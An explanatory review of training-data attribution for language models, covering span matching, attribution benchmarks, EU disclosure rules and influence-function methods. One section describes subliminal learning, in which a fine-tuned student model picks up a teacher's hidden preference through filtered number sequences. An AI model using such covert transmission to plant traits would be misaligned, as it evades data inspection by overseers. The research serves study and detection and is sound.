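Changing a single word breaks an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method, on a 100-point scale that measures how near the top the true source is ranked. Every renamed variable interrupts the match, and the short fragments between them occur in many other programs.

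BM25 can tolerate changes in word order, but it needs shared words. Embedding models can match texts that use different words. These neural networks turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A program can then return the documents whose lists are closest to the answer's. But a document on the same subject can rank highly even if it lacks the fact in question.

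In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark to test this. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine open-weight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and variants of each one. Some variants were paraphrases or new texts built around the same facts, and these count as correct sources. Others were decoys that kept the article's topic and much of its wording but omitted or changed the facts needed for the answer.

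They then asked the models questions about the articles and used each search method to find ten likely sources for every answer. The table shows how often at least one of the ten was correct, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
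| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The first column favors text search because it takes the best of eleven methods separately for each model and form of question. SteerFuse combines an embedding search with a comparison between the answer's tokens and the model's hidden states as it reads each document. ScoringModel is a small neural network that Li and colleagues trained on answers whose sources they knew, with decoys among the wrong choices, and tested on other articles. This training is probably why it does best, but nobody has thousands of answers with known sources for an ordinary pretraining corpus.

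Two of the eleven methods compare wording directly, and they found the source less than 1% of the time. Both use MinHash, which estimates what fraction of two texts' combined wording appears in both. That fraction is very small for a short answer and a long article, even if the article contains the answer word for word. The result is therefore weak evidence about searches for matching spans, and the benchmark did not include OLMoTrace or BM25.

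The embedding searches also relied heavily on the question. For plain questions to Llama 3.1 8B, one of them found a correct source 29% of the time when given both the question and the answer, but only 4% of the time when given the answer alone. Much of their apparent success at tracing answers came from finding articles about the subject of the question.

ScoringModel's lead over text search was biggest for the larger models, so Li and colleagues suggest that larger models' hidden states hold more information about sources. But on the four altered forms of question, the lead grew mainly because text search dropped from 44% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. ScoringModel did about as well for both models (49% and 51%).

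### Linking questions to a small model's training data

Researchers can also use a language model to filter out coincidental matches. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models by Andrej Karpathy. The versions they studied were pretrained on about 97 million web pages from FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational text. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 10,570 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved 100 pages with BM25 and searched the text for the known answer. They then gave a language model, Qwen3-8B, up to 256 words on either side of each match and asked it whether the passage answered the question.

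For 73.9% of the questions in Natural Questions, at least one retrieved page contained the text of the answer, but only 66.2% had a page that answered the question. For SQuAD the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%. In both sets, about a tenth of the questions with a match had only coincidental matches. For example, one question asks whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about. The expected answer, "Rihanna", appeared in a passage about Icelandic musicians.

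These links help predict which questions the models can answer. Karpathy's own 1.9-billion-parameter version correctly answered 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions from memory, but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 pages as when it appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, could answer almost none of the questions.

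Even when Gu and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the models did better on supported questions. On SQuAD, the same 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 67% of supported questions and 55% of unsupported ones. Training on a fact may have helped the model use the passage, but questions about familiar subjects may also be easier. Gu and colleagues did not retrain any model without the pages they found, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Their links also apply only to the older versions of nanochat. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), nanochat now trains on a different collection, ClimbMix.

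### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat OLMoTrace's results as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. The tool is based on the assumption that documents with matching text are likely to have influenced the answer, but it doesn't test this. If fifty pages contain the same sentence, a text search cannot show which of them influenced the answer.

The model might also have produced the words without any of the matching documents. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solves a mathematics competition problem, and one step of its solution appears word for word in the fine-tuning data. The step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMo may have memorised the step, but a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line.

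Matches can also miss the part of an answer that most needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% were in its explanation and 1% were in the decision itself. The decision is presumably only a few words long, so it can't contain many matches, and a text search can reveal little about why the model made it.

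A text search can still save work by narrowing down which documents to test for influence. But it will miss any document that influenced the model without resembling the answer.

### Subliminal learning

The clearest example of such an influence is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student tended to choose owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters discard every sequence that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A search for "owl" in the student's fine-tuning data would therefore find nothing, even though this data caused the change.

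Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's hidden states in a certain direction:

shift = (average hidden state with the instruction) − (average hidden state with a neutral instruction)

The shift affects everything the teacher writes, so it slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student can imitate those choices by learning a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they cancelled the learned shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. This also explains why the effect mostly fails between different models, since the same preference corresponds to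 a different direction in each model and leaves different traces in the numbers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds a measurable trace of this kind in small Pythia models. As pretraining goes on and the effect gets stronger, the first numbers in the teachers' sequences become less varied. This is a change in how often numbers occur across many sequences, so no single sequence would reveal it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same trait, which makes the source even harder to guess.

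Researchers dispute how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. For one Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the rank-32 student, removing the prompt used in fine-tuning lowered the share to 12.9%.

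Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues observed it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Pretraining adjusts all the weights on text from many different writers, so there is little reason to think ordinary facts spread this way. The risk is greater when developers fine-tune a model on text generated by a closely related model.

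### Who can search the training text?

Few developers release their training text. OLMo, Pythia, Amber and the nanochat versions above come with it, but most open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, do not. Liu and colleagues have published the core of their program, so any developer could run it privately on its own data.

Commercial developers publish descriptions of their training data instead. In 2025, OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. OpenAI and Anthropic released further statements in early 2026 under a California law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes these as general accounts that leave out details of the individual datasets.

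Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including fine-tuning data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

| Training content | What developers must disclose | What they may leave out |
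|---|---|---|
| All text together | One of three size ranges | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller datasets |
| Web pages they collected | The crawlers, the dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains and all individual pages |
| Licensed data | Whether they have any, and whether it is text, images or something else | The licensors and the works |
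| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Text written by AI models | Which models wrote it, or a description if they are not on the market | The text itself |

The middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so OLMo's corpus would be in the same range as one several thousand times smaller. Small companies may list fewer domains. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rule, will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

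The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI says it publishes summaries in accordance with this duty. But in August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found serious gaps in the summaries published so far. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) reports that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. If rights holders knew the version, they could check whether a page was in the archive, though not whether the developer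 had filtered it out before training.

By late 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and believed that summaries for another 46 models were missing. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* uses the lab's own method to grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. The French company Pleias received an A+ in both for two of its models. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. The lab also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether developers comply.

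## How can the effect of one training example on an output be estimated?

The direct way to find out whether a document influenced a model's answer is to delete it from the training data, train the model again from the beginning, and compare the two models:

effect of *z* on *q* = (loss on *q* of the model trained without *z*) − (loss on *q* of the model trained with *z*)

Here *z* is the training example, and *q*, the query, is a prompt and the output to be explained. A positive effect means that *z* made the output more probable.

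Nobody can afford to do this for every training example of a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a single pretraining run in the millions of dollars. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) notes that measuring influence exactly can also be provably hard in the worst case.

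Chance also complicates the comparison, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so two models trained on identical data still differ. Researchers can average over many runs, which gives the effect of *z* on a typical model trained this way, or they can fix the starting weights and data order so that only the presence of *z* varies. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call the second approach single-model attribution in *MAGIC*. It is closer to what most people want to know, since they usually ask about one particular model.

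### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replace the deletion with a much smaller change, whose effect they can calculate without retraining. They give *z* a little extra importance, *ε*, in the training loss. For *n* training examples, the new best weights are

*w*(*ε*) = the weights that minimise (1/*n*) × [*L*(*z*₁, *w*) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, *w*)] + *ε* × *L*(*z*, *w*)

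where *L* is the loss on one example. At a minimum the gradient is zero. If *J* stands for the average loss, the first part of the formula, this means that

∇*J*(*w*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *w*(*ε*)) = 0

This holds for every small *ε*, so the left side doesn't change as *ε* changes. Differentiating it with respect to *ε* and then setting *ε* to zero gives

*H* (d*w*/d*ε*) + ∇*L*(*z*, *w*) = 0, and therefore d*w*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *w*)

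*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at the rate

d*L*(*q*)/d*ε* = −∇*L*(*q*, *w*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *w*)

In the average loss, each example has an importance of 1/*n*, so removing *z* corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*:

change in loss on *q* when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*q*, *w*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *w*)

The last factor, the training gradient, describes how strongly the loss on *z* depends on each weight. It is near zero for an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly, and large for an outlier. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a movement of the weights. The weights hardly move in a direction where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples. In a flat direction they move a long way. The query gradient then converts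 the movement into a change in the loss on the query.

The inverse Hessian matters in practice. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7, although some lowered the model's confidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and always predicts *w*. Its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on a number *y* is ½(*w* − *y*)². The average loss is lowest when *w* is the mean of the data, so training gives *w* = 5. Without the 9, training would give *w* = 3, a change of −2.

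The influence function needs only the trained model. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the second derivative is 1 for each number, so *H* = 1. This gives d*w*/d*ε* = 4. Removing the 9 means *ε* = −1/3, so the estimated change in *w* is −4/3, or about −1.33.

When the query is 8, its loss is 4.5 at *w* = 5 and 12.5 at *w* = 3, so removing the 9 raises the loss by 8. The query gradient is 5 − 8 = −3, and the estimated rise is (1/3) × (−3) × 1 × (−4) = 4, half the actual rise.

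Half of the error comes from underestimating the change in *w*. Removing the 9 also removes a third of the training loss's curvature, but the formula uses the original curvature, so it divides 4 by 3 instead of by 2. With the correct change of −2, the estimate would have been (−3) × (−2) = 6. The remaining error of 2 arises because the loss on 8 gets steeper as *w* moves away from 8, but the formula uses the slope at *w* = 5 throughout.

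Both errors shrink as the dataset grows, because each example contributes a smaller share of the curvature and moves *w* less. The table repeats the calculation for larger datasets that also contain a 9 and have a mean of 5.

| Training examples | Real change in *w* | Estimated change | Real rise in loss on 8 | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1.33 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | −0.138 | −0.133 | 0.423 | 0.400 |
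| 300 | −0.01338 | −0.01333 | 0.0402 | 0.0400 |

### Why neural networks need a modified formula

More data doesn't guarantee the same improvement for a neural network, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. But as Grosse and colleagues explain, many settings of a large network's weights can fit the data equally well. The loss is then completely flat in some directions, and *H* has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative in places.

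The usual solution is to replace *H* with a related matrix, *G*, that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant *λ*, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the formula multiplies the training gradient by 1,000 without damping and by about 91 with *λ* = 0.01. Where the curvature is 1, the damping makes almost no difference.

This also means that the formula approximates how the finished model would change if the importance of *z* changed slightly, with a penalty for moving away from the model's present outputs and weights. It doesn't estimate the effect of retraining without *z*. Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss cases where an example helped the model develop a new way of solving problems early in training, because adjusting the finished model may not reveal this.

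### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

For a model with a billion weights, *G* would have a billion times a billion entries. Older methods avoid writing it out by computing *G*⁻¹ times the query gradient through repeated small corrections. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

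EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so that each weight matrix has a separate, smaller block of *G*. Take a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. It has 4 million weights, so its block would still have 16 trillion entries. However, at any one token, the gradient for the weight between input *i* and output *j* is a simple product:

gradient = (value of input *i*) × (gradient with respect to output *j*)

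The entries of the block are averages of products of such gradients. EK-FAC first approximates these entries by averaging the inputs and the output gradients separately and then multiplying the averages. This would be exact if the inputs and output gradients varied independently. The approximation leaves two matrices, one 1,000 by 1,000 and the other 4,000 by 4,000. Together they have about 17 million entries, which a computer can easily handle.

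These two matrices determine a new set of 4 million directions for the layer's weights. In a step called the eigenvalue correction, EK-FAC uses data to measure the average squared gradient along each direction, and replaces the curvature implied by the two matrices with this value. Inverting the block then only requires adding *λ* to each of the 4 million values and dividing by the result.

Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computing resources, but the same fit can be used for every query to a model. In the example, the approximation needs memory for about 21 million numbers, more than five times the number of weights in the layer. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers and treated the attention weights as fixed, so they probably missed some influence that passes through attention.

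For each query, the program multiplies the query gradient by the approximate inverse once, then compares the result with the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. They used a keyword search to select 10,000 sequences per query, which is fast but excludes documents that influenced the model without sharing the query's words. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, which lets many queries share one pass over the training data. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

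Newer software can run attribution methods on larger models, and the amount of training text is now a bigger obstacle than the size of the model. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the speed of several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. But each run covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens.

### Compressing the gradients with TRAK

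Another way to save memory is to shorten the gradients. TRAK, a method by Park and colleagues, multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list of *k* numbers. Each number is the sum of the gradient's entries after each entry is multiplied by a random coefficient, such as 1 or −1. Similar gradients give similar lists, so comparing the lists gives approximately the same results as comparing the gradients. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, shortens gradients from 130 million entries to 4,000.

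TRAK then treats the model as if it were a simple regression on these short lists. For a query *q* and a training example *z*, the formula in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) amounts to

score = *φ*(*q*)ᵀ (*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹ *φ*(*z*) × (1 − *p*)

where *φ* is a shortened gradient, *Φ* is the table of shortened gradients for all the training examples, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for *z*. The matrix *Φ*ᵀ*Φ* replaces the Hessian and has only *k* × *k* entries. The factor 1 − *p* is there because TRAK takes the gradient of log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the log-odds of the correct answer, instead of the ordinary loss.

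For a model with 300 million weights and *k* = 1,024, the random matrix would take up more than a terabyte, according to *TRAK* (2023), so the program generates it in blocks and discards each block after use. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports that the running time grows with *k*. But a small *k* loses information. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) presents a mathematical analysis in which compression shrinks the scores of influential examples more than those of unrelated ones. If *k* is too small, the ranking can no longer separate the two groups.

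### Following the training run

EK-FAC starts from the finished model, though a document had its effect during training. TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the model that the developers saved along the way. An update on *z* lowers the loss on *q* by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. TracIn adds this up over the checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × number of steps) × ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ ∇*L*(*z*)

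TracIn needs no Hessian, but it requires new gradients at every checkpoint and doesn't account for how later training changes an example's effect. In the earlier single-weight toy model with documents A, B and C, TracIn would attribute to A its full update of 0.5, although training without A lowers the final weight by only 0.125.

Unrolling methods take the later updates into account. SOURCE, which approximates them, divides training into segments and assumes that the curvature stays the same within each one. For a segment of *T* steps with learning rate *η*, it multiplies the part of the training gradient that lies in a direction with curvature *μ* by

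[1 − (1 − *ημ*)ᵀ] / *μ* (here the raised T is the number of steps)

The table compares this with the other methods for *η* = 0.01 and 1,000 steps.

| Curvature of the direction | TracIn | SOURCE | Influence function without damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.95 | 1,000 |

SOURCE matches the influence function in steep directions, where training soon cancels any disturbance. It matches TracIn in flat directions, where 1,000 steps are far too few to reach the minimum that the influence function assumes. SOURCE requires both saved checkpoints and an approximation of the curvature at each of them.

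MAGIC calculates the influence exactly. It assigns every training example an importance, normally 1, and treats the entire training run as one formula that gives the loss on the query from these numbers. It then works backwards through every update, using the chain rule, to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each example's importance. In the toy model, the updates on B and C each halve A's initial effect of 0.5, so the derivative of the final weight with respect to A's importance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is the real effect of removing A.

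An exact derivative can still give a wrong prediction for a large change. The derivative for document B is also 0.125, so the predicted effect of removing both A and B is 0.25, but the real effect is 0.375. Ilyas and Engstrom also require a smooth training procedure, in which slightly different data weights lead to only slightly different derivatives. Many standard procedures are not smooth, but small changes often make them smooth.

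MAGIC needs control over the training run, including the starting weights and the order of the data, so outsiders cannot apply it to a finished model. Each new query also needs its own backward calculation through training. Ilyas and Engstrom's language example uses fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and MAGIC's predictions closely matched the results of retraining with a random 1% of the data removed.

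### Estimates from nearby models

The influence formula gives the same result if *z* and *q* swap places, since *H* is symmetric. This suggests estimating influence in reverse, by training the finished model a little on the output and checking which training examples it then predicts better or worse. Berdoz and colleagues take ten steps that make the output more probable and, starting again from the original model, ten steps that make it less probable. They rank the training examples by the absolute difference in loss between the two models. This avoids computing a gradient for each training example, but every new output needs two new models and two passes over the training data. The ranking also doesn't show whether an example made the output more or less probable.

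Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use many nearby models. They replace the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution that favours weights with a low training loss and a short distance from the trained ones. Under this distribution, the effect of giving *z* more importance is

Bayesian influence = −Cov(*L*(*z*, *w*), *L*(*q*, *w*))

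The covariance is positive if the losses on *z* and *q* tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary. In that case, training more on *z* also lowers the loss on *q*.

In the example with 2, 4 and 9, moving *w* from 5 to 5.5 lowers the loss on 9 from 8 to about 6.1 and the loss on 8 from 4.5 to about 3.1. Without the distance penalty, *w* follows a bell curve around 5 with a variance of 1/3, and the covariance of the two losses is about 4.06. This covariance is the estimated rise in the loss on 8 after removing the 9, and it is almost the same as the 4 from the classical formula. The two methods agree less closely when the loss has a more complicated shape than a parabola, because the covariance depends on more of that shape than the curvature at one point.

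Kreer and colleagues obtain the nearby models by starting from the trained weights and repeatedly taking a training step, adding random noise and pulling the weights back towards their original values. After each step, they record the loss on every training example and query under study. The method doesn't require a fit to each layer, and it covers attention as well as feed-forward weights. It also estimates influences between single tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, it linked "3" with "three" and "She" with the French "elle".

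The amount of computation grows with the number of sampled models, because each one must process all the text again. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 samples to compare 400 training sequences with 18 queries. Their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they tested. They acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because EK-FAC needs a lot of computation for fitting, which is worthwhile only with many more sequences or queries.

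In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the method's present limits as 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. The training corpus of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is about 90,000 times larger than that token limit. The slides also list the choice of settings as an open problem. For instance, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights is part of the method's definition of influence, so changing it changes what is measured. Sampling the distribution accurately is also hard, and Kreer and colleagues attribute the method's worse results than EK-FAC in a small language-model test to this difficulty.

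### Token scores, redundancy and distractors

All these methods leave choices open, such as how to combine the scores of a document's tokens. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a study of such choices. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents taught each fact. Some documents described functions that always return the same value, and others gave rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also added distractors, which were single lines that had the same wording and answer as the test question but were about a different function.

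If *N* documents taught a fact, a method's score was the share of them that appeared in its top *N* results. With one document per function, TRAK found it about 90% of the time, but with 50 documents, it found less than 10% of them. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. Distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The other gradient methods did poorly throughout. No gradient method, including TRAK and EK-FAC, found more than 32% of the documents for the sorting rules. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well on both tasks because the functions and rules had distinctive names and words.

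A low score for a redundant document can be correct, since deleting one of 50 documents that teach the same fact changes very little. The benchmark instead counts every document that teaches the fact as a correct source.

Yu and colleagues found another cause by examining individual tokens. A document's gradient combines the gradients of its tokens, so its score can be divided among them. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of the ordinary loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. Once the model has learned a fact well, it may give the token that states the fact a probability of 99%, which makes the factor 0.01. For a word with a probability of only 20%, the factor is 0.8. The most relevant token therefore contributes very little to the document's score, and averaging over more than a hundred words dilutes its contribution further.

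One attempted remedy replaces the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − *p*. The other averages only a document's ten highest token scores. The table shows the share of correct documents found by Grad-Dot, which takes the dot product of the query and training gradients, for functions with 50 documents each and distractors.

| Tokens included | Ordinary loss | Negative log-odds |
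|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 35% |
| Top 10 | 30% | 100% |

Across all tasks, the combination raised the scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points on average. The log-odds also helped in a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts and documents. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts dropped by 40% if TRAK had used the log-odds, compared with 8% if it hadn't. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test.

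The improvement is surprising because the influence function was derived for the training loss. A likely explanation is that the derivation considers only a tiny change to one example. The model's confidence in a well-learned token makes the loss gradient for that token small, but the model would lose that confidence if all the documents that teach the fact were missing from its training data. The log-odds may therefore be better for finding groups of documents that matter together.

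The study covers only single-token answers and models fine-tuned on one task. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and there is no obvious way to choose it for a real corpus, where nobody knows the correct sources.

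## How accurate are these estimates, and what have they shown?

Yu and colleagues scored attribution methods by how many of the documents that taught a fact they could find. A method that scores poorly on this test may still correctly predict the effect of deleting one of those documents. Other researchers use different tests, and the methods that do best on one test often do poorly on another.

### Three tests and what they reward

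The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example and comparing the real effect with the estimate. In a large training set, most of these effects are tiny, and random differences between two training runs can easily be larger than the effect being measured.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the estimates predict the effect of removing many training examples at once. Ilyas and Engstrom used it to test MAGIC, their method, which works backwards through the whole training run. They drew random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%. They trained a model on each subset and recorded its loss on the query. They also predicted each loss by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and real losses, so 1 means the predicted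 order is exactly right and 0 means the two orders are uncorrelated. Here is an invented example with four subsets.

| Subset | Real loss | Predicted loss | Real rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 3.1 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. This score is high even though the range of predicted losses is about 14 times too wide. The LDS measures how well a method orders random groups. It is a weak test of whether the top-ranked document is the most influential, and it hardly tests redundancy. If 50 documents state the same fact, a random 1% of the data will almost never include all of them.

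Retrieval tests don't require retraining the model. Researchers label the documents that state a fact and count how many of them a method ranks near the top. These tests check whether a document supports the fact, so it counts as correct even if the model would have given the same answer without it. A keyword search can get a perfect score without using the model.

### How the methods compare in practical use

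Even the LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, which is too expensive for large models. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested attribution methods on three tasks that developers might want them for, and compared them with simpler tools.

One task was to find unsafe training examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 of them into 10,000 harmless conversations, and each method ranked every example by its influence on other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the harmless conversations also included refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. A score of 1 means all the unsafe examples rank above all the harmless ones, while a random order would score less than 0.01.

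Another task was to find the documents that support a fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in these documents, such as Microsoft with Google, to make word matching less helpful. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B. Rep-Sim compares hidden states, and Grad-Sim compares the directions of gradients. LESS is a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Share of supporting documents in the top 50 |
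|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| Rep-Sim | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | – | – | 0.236 |

An ordinary classifier found the unsafe examples better than any attribution method, and the refusals barely affected it. For facts, Jiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that attribution consistently outperforms the baselines. On Llama 3.1 8B, Grad-Sim scored 0.626 and Rep-Sim 0.625, but Grad-Dot, which also accounts for gradient length, scored 0.226, below BM25.

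The last task was to choose training data. For a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.8% on seven tests. Grad-Sim raised this to 50.3% but needed 11 times as much computation. BM25 also reached 50.3%, with almost no extra computation, and a classifier that rates the educational value of web pages reached 50.6% with 7% more computation. When Jiao and colleagues selected fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, Grad-Sim and LESS both did worse than the average of three random selections on all three target tests.

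### The dispute over validity

Critics have theoretical reasons to expect such results. Training a large network doesn't reach a minimum of the loss, and the Hessian has no inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes, such as damping, move the estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out of training.

The other objection is that the scores depend partly on chance. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compares influence scores for 200 test examples between models that differ only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the batch size. It found that all the methods were extremely sensitive to the starting weights. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn were inconsistent between two training runs of a small network on handwritten digits, even though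 the only change was swapping the order of two examples.

However, the 2021 study found that real leave-one-out effects were among the least stable quantities of all. If deleting a document helps in one training run and hurts in the next, no estimate can be right about both. Ilyas and Engstrom express this as a formula for the average squared error of any prediction:

error = (prediction − average result over runs)² + (variance of the results between runs)

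A better method can reduce only the first term. Removing the second requires holding the starting weights and the data order fixed, as MAGIC does.

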